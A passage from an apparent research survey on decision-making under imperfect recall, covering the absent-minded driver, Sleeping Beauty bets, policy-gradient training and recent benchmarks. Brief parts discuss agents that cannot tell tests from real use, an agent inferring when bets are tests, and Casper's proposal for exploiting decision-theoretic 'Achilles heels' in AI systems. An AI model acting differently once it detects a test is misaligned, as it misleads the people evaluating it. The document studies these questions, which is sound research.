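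Copying has the same effect as erasing memory. Thousands of phones may run the same recommendation program, and no copy has a record of what the others have just done. Developers can also restart a program many times from one saved state, and each run begins with no record of the earlier ones. Sometimes discarding information saves computation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker relied on simplified models of the game that left out details of past play.

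In all these cases the agent follows the same policy at every moment that looks the same to it, which can make it worthwhile to act at random. If the recommendation program always makes the same choice, every user sees the same item and the company learns little, whereas a random choice on each phone tests many items at once. An agent that never makes the same observation twice in an episode gains nothing from randomising, because some deterministic policy does at least as well.

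### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, with a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look alike, and he knows he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

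If he plans always to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans always to continue, he gets 1. Suppose he plans to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which is better than 1. But if he reasoned this way at every intersection, he would exit at the first and get 0.

He does better by randomising. Let p be the probability that he continues at each intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan's value is

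4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the value is 4/3. Setting p = 2/3 is the ex ante optimal policy, the best one as judged before the episode begins.

Whether he still wants to follow it at an intersection depends partly on where he thinks he is. In 300 drives with p = 2/3, he faces the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times. Generalised thirding counts visits, so it gives the first exit a probability of 3/5 and the second 2/5. Generalised double halving divides the probability of each complete drive equally among the visits in that drive. A third of drives end at the first exit and the rest reach both, so the first exit gets 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3, and the second gets 1/3.

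It also depends on what he thinks his present choice implies about what he does at the other intersection. Under causal decision theory (CDT), he considers only what the choice would cause, so he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection whatever he does at this one. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), he treats the choice as evidence about what he does at the other intersection, so he expects any change of plan to apply at both.

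Under CDT, exiting is worth 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second. Continuing is worth 1 at the second intersection. At the first it is worth 2, because the driver will then exit for 4 with probability 1/3 and continue for 1 with probability 2/3.

- With thirding, exiting is worth 2/5 · 4 = 8/5 and continuing is worth 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.
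- With halving, exiting is worth 1/3 · 4 = 4/3 and continuing is worth 2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 1 = 5/3. He wants to continue.

The causal halver's two options are equally good only when p, the probability of continuing, is about 0.743. Under EDT, the double halver rather than the thirder chooses the best plan. Every drive includes at least one intersection, so an evidential double halver who reaches one still values each p at 4p − 3p² and chooses 2/3. An evidential thirder counts a drive past both exits twice in his beliefs and also credits his choice with changing both decisions, so his only stable plan is to continue with probability 4/9.

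| Decision theory | Beliefs | Stable p | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| EDT | Double halving | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT | Double halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT | Thirding | 0.444 | 1.185 |

Piccione and Rubinstein presented the conflict between planning and acting as a paradox and had no firm view on how to resolve it. They found it plausible, though not always right, to assume that the driver's other choice stays fixed. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different considerations at the bar and on the road, but that this creates no inconsistency. A developer can ask which value of p training produces without settling that dispute.

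### Causal thirding and the slope of ex ante value

The match between CDT and thirding holds for every problem of this kind. To see why, we can treat the driver's probability of continuing, c, and of exiting, e, as separate variables, which makes the ex ante value 4ce + c². Its slope is 4c with respect to e and 4e + 2c with respect to c, and both equal 8/3 at the optimal policy. This is the expected number of intersections per drive, 5/3, times the payoff of 8/5 that the causal thirder expected from either action.

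In general, let F be the expected number of times per episode that the agent makes some observation. Let Q(a) be the payoff that a causal thirder who makes this observation expects from taking action a this once and following the policy everywhere else. The slope of the ex ante value with respect to the probability of a is

F · Q(a).

The proof takes a few steps.

- The probability of a complete episode is a product with one factor for each decision or chance event.
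- Suppose the probability of a rises by a tiny amount ε wherever the agent makes the observation. Multiplying out the products gives some terms in which one factor has changed, which are proportional to ε, and others in which several have changed, which are proportional to ε² or less. Only the first kind affects the slope.
- Each of these terms describes an agent that reaches one particular visit by following the policy, takes action a there, and follows the policy again afterwards. The slope is therefore a sum over visits, in which each visit contributes its probability times the expected payoff from taking a there.
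- Generalised thirding gives each visit its probability divided by F. The sum is therefore F times the causal thirder's expected payoff.

Both assumptions come from the product rule for derivatives. The rule changes one factor at a time, as a causal decision-maker does, and adds one term per visit, as a thirder does.

At a first-order stationary point, all the actions a policy uses after a given observation have the same slope, and no unused action has a larger one, so a small shift in probability between actions gives no first-order gain. Since F is the same for all actions after a given observation, dividing by it turns this condition into the causal thirder's test, that no available action looks better than those in use. (If the policy never leads to an observation, all the slopes there are zero and the test doesn't apply.) Tewolde and colleagues (2023) conclude that the policies endorsed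 by CDT with generalised thirding are exactly the stationary points of ex ante value, also called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that every ex ante optimal policy passes the causal thirder's test. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended their approach to multiplayer games and showed that such policies always exist.

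### What policy-gradient training does

Developers often train agents with policy-gradient training, which changes a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected payoff fastest. They rarely know the slope of the expected payoff, so they estimate it from sampled episodes. For each decision in an episode, the training program adds to the estimate the episode's payoff times the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. Actions that precede high payoffs therefore become more likely.

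For the driver, a drive that ends at the first exit contributes nothing, because its payoff is 0. A drive home has two decisions, so it contributes 4 · (1/p − 1/(1 − p)). A drive to the motel contributes 1 · (1/p + 1/p). Weighting these by their probabilities, p(1 − p) and p², gives

4(1 − 2p) + 2p = 4 − 6p.

This is the slope of the ex ante value, so training moves p toward 2/3. The trained driver continues about two times in three.

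A causal thirder would endorse that policy, but the trained system doesn't need to represent a probability of 3/5 for being at the first exit. It can store p as a single adjustable number. The 3/5 comes from analysing the policy as if a reasoner had chosen it, and the same policy also fits an evidential double halver. The training method counts visits for the same reason that a summed loss produces thirder predictions, since both add one term per occurrence.

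### Double halving and the ex ante optimum

A companion result holds for EDT with generalised double halving. The probability of making an observation at least once doesn't depend on what the agent does after making it. An evidential double halver's expected payoff is therefore the ex ante value up to a fixed scale and shift, so she ranks her options as she would have before the episode. She endorses a policy if no change to its action probabilities for a single observation would raise the ex ante value.

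The evidential double halver's test is stricter than the causal thirder's because it covers large changes to a policy as well as small ones. It is weaker than ex ante optimality, which also covers changing the responses to several observations at once. So every ex ante optimal policy passes this test, and every policy that passes it also passes the causal thirder's.

Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which the three standards differ. An agent chooses left, centre or right in a situation it may face twice, and later chooses X or Y. It earns 5 for choosing left, then right, then X, 1 for choosing right the first time and then Y, and nothing otherwise.

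| Policy | Value | Causal thirder endorses | Evidential double halver endorses | Ex ante optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Right, Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Left or right with equal probability, X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The causal thirder sees no reason to stop choosing centre, because choosing something else only once can never earn the 5. Training also has trouble moving an agent away from policies close to this one. If the agent chooses left and right with probability 0.005 each, it earns the 5 about once in 40,000 episodes, so the estimated slope will usually be zero.

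When an agent never makes the same observation twice in an episode, the two tests are equivalent, but a poor policy can still pass both. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that chooses left or right, forgets which it chose, and chooses again. It earns 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times, and 0 for a mismatch. Always going left passes both tests, since changing either choice alone produces a mismatch. If the policy starts with a probability of going right below 1/3 at both decisions, following the slopes drives both probabilities to zero. Raising the reward for going right twice can make the lost reward as large as you like, but it also shrinks the range of starting points from which training goes wrong.

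### How hard each kind of policy is to find

A single agent with perfect recall can compute its best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. With imperfect recall, finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method.

Tewolde and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a task for a forgetful agent. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause involves three true-or-false variables. In the task, a clause is picked at random and the agent gives a value to each of its variables in turn, without remembering the clause or its earlier answers. It earns 1 if its answers satisfy the clause. Because the agent cannot tell which clause it is working on, it has to treat a variable the same way in every clause. It can guarantee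 a payoff of 1 only if a single assignment satisfies every clause, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

Finding a policy that a causal thirder would endorse is easier. At very high precision the problem is CLS-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can in principle solve by following a smooth function uphill, though the path may be extremely long. A CLS-complete problem cannot be NP-hard unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are the same, and most researchers believe they are different.

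| Goal | Very high precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether any policy reaches a given ex ante value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Finding a policy for EDT with double halving, few actions per observation | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Finding a policy for CDT with thirding | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

Researchers believe that PLS, a similar class for searches that improve a solution in discrete steps, is larger than CLS. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can solve the evidential problem with many actions per observation, even to moderate precision.

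Tewolde and colleagues ask whether these results make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The left-or-right example is a reason for caution, because a policy that is easy to find can still be much worse than the best one. The results explain why developers of large systems can realistically hope to find a stationary point but seldom a guaranteed optimum.

### The 2026 benchmarks

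Until recently, researchers studied these problems mainly with pen and paper. In February 2026, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues published the first set of benchmarks in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*. The set has 61 problems, the largest with about 23 million nodes (points that an episode can reach).

In 23 of these problems, the agent searches a network of people for hidden groups of suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and privacy rules make it forget anyone unsuitable. This is like playing Battleship while forgetting every miss. Another 18 problems are randomly generated. The remaining 20 model an agent that cannot tell a test from real use, which generally gives it a reason to behave well in both.

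The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the optimum if it finishes, with methods that search only for stationary points. Three were plain gradient descent (used here to maximize), an optimistic version that predicts the next gradient, and AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes. The rest were forms of regret matching, a technique from poker programs. Regret matching, which has no step size to tune, keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current policy, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

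The researchers ran each stationary-point method from 12 random starting policies and reported the median. A run ended when the policy was within one millionth of satisfying the stationary-point conditions, after 6,000 steps, or after four hours (twelve hours for the three largest search problems).

| Method | Reached the best value any method found | Converged |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36.1% | 27.9% |
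| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 98.4% |
| Regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| Regret matching+ | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Predictive regret matching | 73.8% | 78.7% |

Regret matching+ resets negative totals to zero, and the predictive version also uses an estimate of the next slope. The paper mainly claims that regret matching consistently beats gradient descent and its variants, and is often orders of magnitude faster. This claim is fair for plain gradient descent, especially since the researchers gave it the best of four step sizes. It is too strong for AMSGrad, which converged more often than any form of regret matching, though with the best of 27 settings. AMSGrad was also faster on the large search problems but tended to end with lower values. On a problem with 2.2 million nodes, it reached 15.87 in 23 minutes, while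 regret matching reached 16.36 in 2 hours and 22 minutes.

On the problems the paper discusses in most detail, the stationary-point methods matched every optimum Gurobi confirmed, but the full results are less favourable. On a random problem with about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi took 1 hour and 52 minutes to confirm an optimum of 1.00, while the other methods stopped within seconds at values between 0.90 and 0.97.

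A stationary point can be much worse than that. In one example, the paper's setup is equivalent to one where an agent faces the same situation four times and earns 16 only if it chooses A twice and then B twice. Its best policy is to choose A half the time, for a value of 1. Regret matching takes such a large first step that it lands on "always A" or "always B", earns nothing, and stays there, because changing any one choice would not earn the 16. Gradient descent finds the optimum if it starts close enough. In another example the results are reversed, and in a third every method usually fails. With one choice of numbers for the third, about 89% of random starting points lead to a value of 0.1 when 8.1 is available.

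A causal thirder would endorse all these end points. Two developers could therefore train agents on the same task with different algorithms and get very different behaviour, even though both policies fit the same anthropic assumption and decision theory.

### Memory in the context window

The driver's problem disappears if he can keep notes, but Piccione and Rubinstein assume he can't. A language model acting as an agent usually can. Its context window, the text it can take in at once, often contains a record of its earlier steps. With that record, the second intersection looks different from the first, so the policy can continue at the first and exit at the second, for the full payoff of 4.

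Unreliable notes also change the best policy. Suppose the driver's notes let him recognise the second intersection with probability q, and he exits when he does. If he continues with probability p whenever he doesn't recognise where he is, his expected payoff is 4p − 3(1 − q)p². Once q reaches 1/3, the best choice of p is 1, so he gains nothing by randomising if his notes work at least one time in three. His expected payoff at q = 1/3 is 2, compared with 4/3 without notes.

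Imperfect recall remains when the record is missing, as it is between parallel copies, between separate conversations, or after a program deletes old steps to make room. Even then, two visits may differ in some random detail, like the fly on Beauty's wall. The driver can't work out where he is from a detail unrelated to his position. But if the detail changes independently between intersections, he can use it instead of a coin, continuing for two thirds of its possible values and exiting for the rest. His policy would then look deterministic to anyone who could see the detail.

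### Inexact gradients

The theorem is about the true slope of ex ante value. Slopes estimated from sampled episodes differ from the true one, but the errors tend to cancel with enough episodes and small enough steps. Changes that developers make to the formula for other reasons, such as dividing by answer length in GRPO, can introduce a bias that more sampling does not remove.

Suppose developers subtract the average payoff from each drive's payoff, which leaves the expected slope unchanged, and then divide each drive's total by its number of decisions. The expected adjustment to p becomes

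2 − p − 1.5p².

This is zero when p is about 0.869, where the ex ante value is only 1.21. Drives that end at the first exit have the lowest payoff and only one decision, so their penalty counts in full, while the terms from longer drives count half. Training therefore makes the driver continue too often.

Averaging within each episode turned a thirder predictor into a halfer, but the driver trained this way matches neither the causal thirder's plan (p = 0.667) nor the causal halver's (p = 0.743). The number of decisions now depends on the driver's own actions, so dividing by it changes which actions training rewards as well as how much each visit counts.

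Neural networks also depart from the theorem because they use the same parameters for many observations, whereas the theorem assumes that training can adjust the action probabilities for each observation separately. An adjustment that improves a network's driving at one intersection may change what it does in an unrelated situation. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem in the 2026 benchmarks by storing a separate set of probabilities for each observation and computing exact slopes from the complete tree of possible episodes. They left reinforcement learning on larger problems to future work.

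## What observed choices can reveal about an assumption

Bets are the usual way to measure a belief from outside. Someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains presumably gives rain a probability of 0.7. This test would be convenient for AI agents, since developers can record an agent's choices more easily than they can interpret its network. The test fails in the Sleeping Beauty problem because Beauty may buy the same ticket twice, so the most she will pay depends on what she wants and how she decides, as well as on what she believes.

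### A coupon that pays on tails

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) has a machine offer to sell Beauty a coupon each time she wakes, which pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong's Beauty has no self-locating credence and uses only the coin's probability of 1/2. She pays no more than the limit she would have set on Sunday for all her awakenings, knowing that she will make the same decision at both awakenings if the coin landed tails.

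Suppose she values the total gain over her awakenings, which Armstrong treats as copies of her. At a price of x, she gains 1 − x twice after tails and loses x once after heads, so the coupon is worth

½ · 2(1 − x) − ½ · x = 1 − 3x/2.

She therefore buys at any price below £2/3, which looks like the behaviour of a thirder, whose credence in tails is 2/3. If she values the average gain over her copies instead, the coupon is worth

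½ · (1 − x) − ½ · x = ½ − x,

and she buys only below £1/2, like a halfer.

If her average also covers n bystanders who gain and lose nothing, her limit rises to (2n + 2)/(3n + 4), which equals the credence in tails that SSA gives with n background moments in the reference class. She pays up to 60p with two bystanders and almost 67p with very many.

Selfish agents are harder to classify, because two agents who would both call themselves selfish can have different limits. Suppose there is no Sunday and no memory loss. After heads, a machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and after tails it creates both. The two are alike except for their names. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she gives no weight to a heads world containing only Snow White, and her limit is £2/3. If she also cares about whoever has her psychology when she doesn't exist, her limit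 is £1/2.

Agents that are not identical cannot assume they will make the same choice. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory handles such agents with "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how two agents' decisions are related that come true if both agents hold them. An agent accepts such a belief with any other agent that would also accept it, then maximises expected utility using ordinary probabilities.

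Under the theory, the odds a philosopher will accept in the Presumptuous Philosopher problem depend on what the philosopher values. If the larger universe contains a trillion trillion copies of the philosopher and the smaller one contains a single copy, a philosopher who values the total over all copies will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. A selfish philosopher, on Armstrong's account, accepts only even odds.

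The doomsday argument also has a counterpart in choices. Suppose two independent events each have probability 1/2. The first would raise the number of humans who ever live from 200 billion to 200 trillion, and the second would not affect it. Someone who cares about the average welfare of all humans would value a coupon that pays £1 if the second event happens about 500 times as much as the same coupon on the first, because a pound raises the average more in a small population. This preference comes entirely from caring about average welfare, though an observer might conclude that the person expects humanity to die out soon.

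### Which pairings escape a sure loss

Philosophers have tried to settle what Beauty should believe by asking which beliefs would expose her to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. In the 2009 thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs showed that it works only against halfers who use causal decision theory, and added a second one against thirders who use evidential decision theory.

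Both series begin with a bet on Sunday and repeat a second bet at every awakening. With Briggs's small sweetener set at one dollar, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Series A: Sunday | −13 | +16 |
| Series A: each awakening | +11 | −9 |
| Series A: total | −2 | −2 |
| Series B: Sunday | +17 | −14 |
| Series B: each awakening | −19 | +6 |
| Series B: total | −2 | −2 |

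Everyone accepts the Sunday bets, since the coin is fair and the gains are larger than the losses. On waking in series A, a causal halfer reasons that accepting now will add $11 after heads and cost $9 after tails, whatever she does on the other day. The bet seems to be worth 11/2 − 9/2, or $1, so she takes it and loses $2 overall. An evidential halfer expects to make the same choice at both tails awakenings, so she values the bet at 11/2 − 18/2, or −$3.50, and refuses it.

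| Pairing | Limit for the £1 coupon | Value of waking bet A | Value of waking bet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 0.50 | +1.00 | −6.50 |
| Causal thirder | 0.67 | −2.33 | −2.33 |
| Evidential halfer | 0.67 | −3.50 | −3.50 |
| Evidential thirder | 0.80 | −8.33 | +1.67 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer refuse both waking bets, and they always agree about bets of this kind. Let P(w) be the probability of a world, N(w) the number of awakenings in it and X(w) the payoff of the bet each time. A causal thirder gives each world a credence proportional to P(w) · N(w) and multiplies it by X(w). An evidential halfer gives it a credence of P(w) and multiplies it by a payoff of N(w) · X(w). Both accept the bet exactly when the sum of

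P(w) · N(w) · X(w)

over all worlds is positive. Briggs proves that anyone who follows this rule is safe from Dutch books, by comparing her with an imaginary agent who bets once per world at stakes multiplied by the expected number of awakenings.

The evidential thirder counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her payoff. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, a forum post by a halfer, simulates a similar mistake. If heads has a probability of about 1/3 and one then counts guesses per awakening, the share of heads falls to about 1/5, which matches the evidential thirder's coupon limit of 80p. The post predicts that halfers and thirders who avoid this mistake will accept the same bets.

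The offer of a bet can itself be evidence. Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders in which Beauty makes one bet on Sunday, winning $15 on heads and losing $15 on tails, and another after waking, losing $20 on heads and winning $10 on tails. With one waking bet, she loses $5 overall either way. But if she knows the bookmaker comes only on Mondays, she can infer the day from his arrival, and she refuses the waking bet. If he also comes on Tuesdays, she wins the waking bet twice after tails and gains $5 overall. Anyone testing an AI agent with bets needs to consider what it can infer from their timing, because an agent that works out when the tests occur will answer a different question from the one intended.

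Draper and Pust pointed out in 2008 that Lewis's halfer has a weakness that doesn't depend on her decision theory. Her credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday and rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. She would therefore accept a Sunday bet that loses $11 on heads and wins $12 on tails, and then a Monday bet that wins $9 on heads and loses $14 on tails. She loses $2 either way. A double halfer refuses the Monday bet because her credence in heads is still 1/2.

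Philosophers disagree about what these losses prove. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing and attributes the loss in series A to causal decision theory, because that theory has Beauty treat her other self as free to choose differently. Schwarz argues in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* that a halfer who is open to a Dutch book need not be irrational. On either view, a sure loss shows at most that a combination of belief and decision theory is faulty, not which part is at fault.

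### Beyond simple bets

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Conitzer attaches three conditions to the causal thirder's protection. Beauty must know in advance which bets she will be offered, she must be offered the same bet at awakenings she cannot tell apart, and no bet may affect her later awakenings or the outcome of another bet.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) dropped the last restriction and studied decisions with imperfect recall in general. As stated in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), their theorem is that a causal thirder endorses exactly those policies where shifting a little probability towards any action would not, to first order, raise ex ante value. The best policy is always one of these, so a causal thirder can always endorse a policy that avoids an avoidable sure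 loss, but she may also endorse one that doesn't.

For example, suppose Beauty wakes twice however the coin lands, and each time she may keep or cancel a subscription. Keeping it both times costs $1, cancelling both times costs nothing, and cancelling only once costs $2. A causal thirder who expects to keep it at the other awakening sees that cancelling now would raise the cost from $1 to $2, so she keeps it both times and loses a dollar for certain. An evidential double halfer expects that if she cancels now, she also cancels at the other awakening, so she cancels both times and loses nothing.

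*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) describes a set of bets on which evidential agents are certain to lose money, whether they are halfers or thirders. Researchers wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday and erase her memory in between. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

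| | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | +22 | −20 |
| Bet in every white or black room | −24 | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

In a white room, Beauty can rule out only the outcome "black, then grey". Each of the other three outcomes has two awakenings, one of them in a white room, so SSA, SIA and double halfing all give "opposite" a probability of 2/3. If Beauty follows causal decision theory, she values the bet at 2/3 · 9 − 1/3 · 24, or −$2, and refuses it. If she follows evidential decision theory, she thinks that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one. She then expects to win $18 if the second coin comes up "opposite", so she values the bet at $4 and accepts.

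Briggs's proof links Beauty's choices only at awakenings that look the same to her, and the theorem about evidential double halvers and ex ante value makes a similar assumption. So neither result covers an agent that treats its choices in similar but distinguishable situations as evidence about one another.

### An exploitable weakness?

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) suggests that flaws like these could survive in very capable AI systems. It defines an "Achilles heel" as a flaw that designers or training can introduce, that persists over time, and that causes obviously bad decisions in rare situations while hardly affecting ordinary performance. Sleeping Beauty assumptions are one candidate, since few ordinary tasks depend on them. An adversary could offer series A to a system known to reason as a causal halfer, or Conitzer's bets to one known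 to be evidential.

Casper also proposes that developers could instil the assumptions by presenting a system with Sleeping Beauty problems and rewarding correct guesses once per experiment to encourage halfing, or once per awakening to encourage thirding. The calculations for averaged and summed losses support this method for predictions, at least within the situations used in training.

The rest of the suggestion is speculative, and Casper reports no experiment. The adversary would have to convince the system that it may wake more than once. Casper notes that doing this honestly requires several startups and shutdowns, and that deception might fail or have unpredictable effects. Training can also remove the weakness. If developers train an agent on series A with unbiased policy gradients, its expected total payoff falls linearly as its probability of accepting the waking bet rises, so training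 has no poor stationary point to get stuck at. A lasting weakness would more plausibly come from a biased gradient, or from a system applying a rule learned elsewhere to bets it was not trained on.

### Newcomb's problem and the simulated chooser

An agent can also be unsure whether it is making the real choice or is part of someone's attempt to predict that choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already inside.

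Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that works by simulating the agent. If the simulated agent takes one box, this causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. Suppose a causal agent thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, and cares about the real agent's winnings. Then the expected value of taking one box is $499,500 higher than that of taking both (0.5 · $1,000,000 − 0.5 · $1,000).

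Halfing and thirding give different probabilities when the predictor is right only 75% of the time. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box at random, and after tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box according to the simulated choice. As in Sleeping Beauty, the agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails. Halfing gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits it equally between the simulated and the real agent, so the probability of being the simulation is 1/4. Thirding gives each of the three situations the same probability, so the probability of being the simulation is 1/3.

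With a million dollars at stake, both causal agents take one box, so their choice doesn't show which rule they use. With a smaller prize, their choices can differ. The table gives the advantage of taking one box rather than both.

| Possible prize in the opaque box | Causal thirder | Causal halfer | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | +$332,667 | +$249,250 | +$499,000 |
| $2,500 | +$167 | −$125 | +$250 |
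| $1,500 | −$167 | −$375 | −$250 |

The thirder takes one box whenever the prize is over $2,000, which is also the best policy ex ante. The halfer does so only when the prize is over $3,000. But an evidential agent that never suspects it is in a simulation also switches at $2,000, so, as with the coupon, switching there doesn't show that an agent is a thirder.

Cooper and colleagues then ask whether some set of self-locating beliefs would always let a causal agent endorse the ex ante optimal policy. They describe each predictor or similar agent by a dependence function, which gives the probability that it takes each action for each policy the agent might have. Some dependence functions work as if the predictor sampled N of the agent's choices each time the predictor acted. The agent's credence in being at a given point is then proportional to the expected number of times that point occurs,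 multiplied by N.

In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice without remembering the first choice. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and usually followed the majority. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a probability of 1/7 of being real. Three policies pass the causal test: always defecting, cooperating with probability 0.36 and cooperating with probability 0.88. Ex ante, the 0.88 policy is the best possible, worth about 2.19, and the 0.36 policy is the worst, worth about 1.68.

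Cooper and colleagues' broadest rule, "generalised generalised thirding", does not need the simulations. It requires only that the dependence function be differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere. Under this rule, a causal agent can endorse every ex ante optimal policy. They also show that if the function jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always makes this possible.

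Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box exactly when the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 1/2. The best policy is to take one box with probability exactly 1/2, which secures the million and adds the $1,000 half the time. A causal agent will randomise only if both actions seem equally good. But doubling the $1,000 makes taking both boxes more attractive without changing the best policy, so beliefs that made the two actions seem equally good before no longer do. Cooper and colleagues require that beliefs not depend on the payoffs, so the agent can't adjust its beliefs to make the actions seem equally good again.

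Simulation can also make selfish agents look cooperative. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), two AI agents watch a simulation of their own prisoner's dilemma before choosing. The simulated agents watch a further simulation, and so on, with a 1% chance of stopping at each level. On average there are 99 simulated pairs for each real pair, so a thirder assigns a 1% probability to being real. An agent gains from defecting only if it is real, whereas defecting in a simulation can lead the agents in the levels above to retaliate. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even between agents that care only about their own real payoffs. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because the setup also supports outcomes in which one agent extorts the other.

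### Do self-locating credences only encode goals?

Adlam (2024) suggests in *Against Self-Location* that some of these beliefs may have no correct value, which would help explain why bets have such trouble isolating them. Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has superficially self-locating uncertainty. Each possible time belongs to a different possible world, and facts about sleep make some times more likely. With pure self-locating uncertainty, all the possibilities belong to the same world. If a machine makes two identical copies of a person and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green, each copy can wonder which it is even with a complete description of the world.

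No physical process places the person in one copy or the other, so Adlam argues that no physical probability can determine the credence. Practical aims don't determine it either, because they have to be settled first. Suppose each copy may buy a ticket that pays $1 if its hair is blue. Someone who plans for the copies before the procedure, and cares about them equally, would want each to pay up to 50 cents. Someone who cares twice as much about the blue-haired copy would want each to pay up to 67 cents. The price reflects how much the planner cares about each copy, although it could be mistaken for a credence. Adlam also rejects the principle that one must divide credence equally between such copies, and concludes that any division consistent with the laws of probability is permissible.

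An obvious objection is that science seems to need these credences. If a theory of a very large universe implies that every possible measurement result occurs somewhere, physicists can test it only by assigning a probability to being among the observers who get a particular result. Without these probabilities, the theory is compatible with any data. Adlam largely accepts this consequence, and argues that some reasoning about multiverses, the simulation hypothesis and Boltzmann brains (observers produced by random fluctuations) may lack a sound basis. Scientists who find that reasoning indispensable have a reason to reject Adlam's argument, but the usefulness of the reasoning doesn't show where the correct credences would come from.

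The practical half of Adlam's argument is convincing for trained predictors. If developers train a predictor to guess whether it is Monday or Tuesday when the coin has landed tails, and add up the loss from both days equally, it gives Monday a probability of 1/2. If they count every Tuesday error double, it gives Monday 1/3. The developers' choice of weights determines the answer, as concern for the copies does in the ticket example.

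### Evidence beyond bets

To attribute a rule to a system, researchers would first need to know what it values. They can specify the reward, but the system may have learned to pursue something slightly different, so they would also need to vary who benefits from a bet. If a second copy's winnings go to someone else, an agent that values only its own present winnings should respond differently from one that values the copies' total winnings.

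The next step is to test its decision theory where the anthropic rules agree, as in Conitzer's white room, where all three give 2/3. An agent that understands the setup, values total winnings and accepts the bet there is probably reasoning evidentially. If the same agent then pays up to 67p for Armstrong's coupon, it is betting as an evidential halfer would. Refusing the white-room bet is less informative, because a causal agent refuses it and so does an agent that follows the best plan made on Sunday and has no self-locating credence.

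Researchers can avoid part of this problem by reading probabilities directly from a predictor's outputs, both on waking and after it learns that it is Monday. They should not reward the predictor for these outputs, because if an agent earns money for accuracy, its best report depends on whether it values total or average earnings, as with the coupon. Records of the training loss would also help, since they show which answer training favoured. A language model's answer to Newcomb's problem is weaker evidence, because the model may just be repeating a published argument.

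Even all of this might not distinguish a causal thirder from an agent that follows a good plan without any belief about where it is. Both accept the same simple bets, and policy-gradient training can produce either. Evidence from inside the network could distinguish them, but researchers would have to find an internal quantity that tracks the probability of tails across many versions of the problem, change it, and check that the system's predictions and bets both shift as a thirder's would.

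## How a preference for simple programs locates an observer

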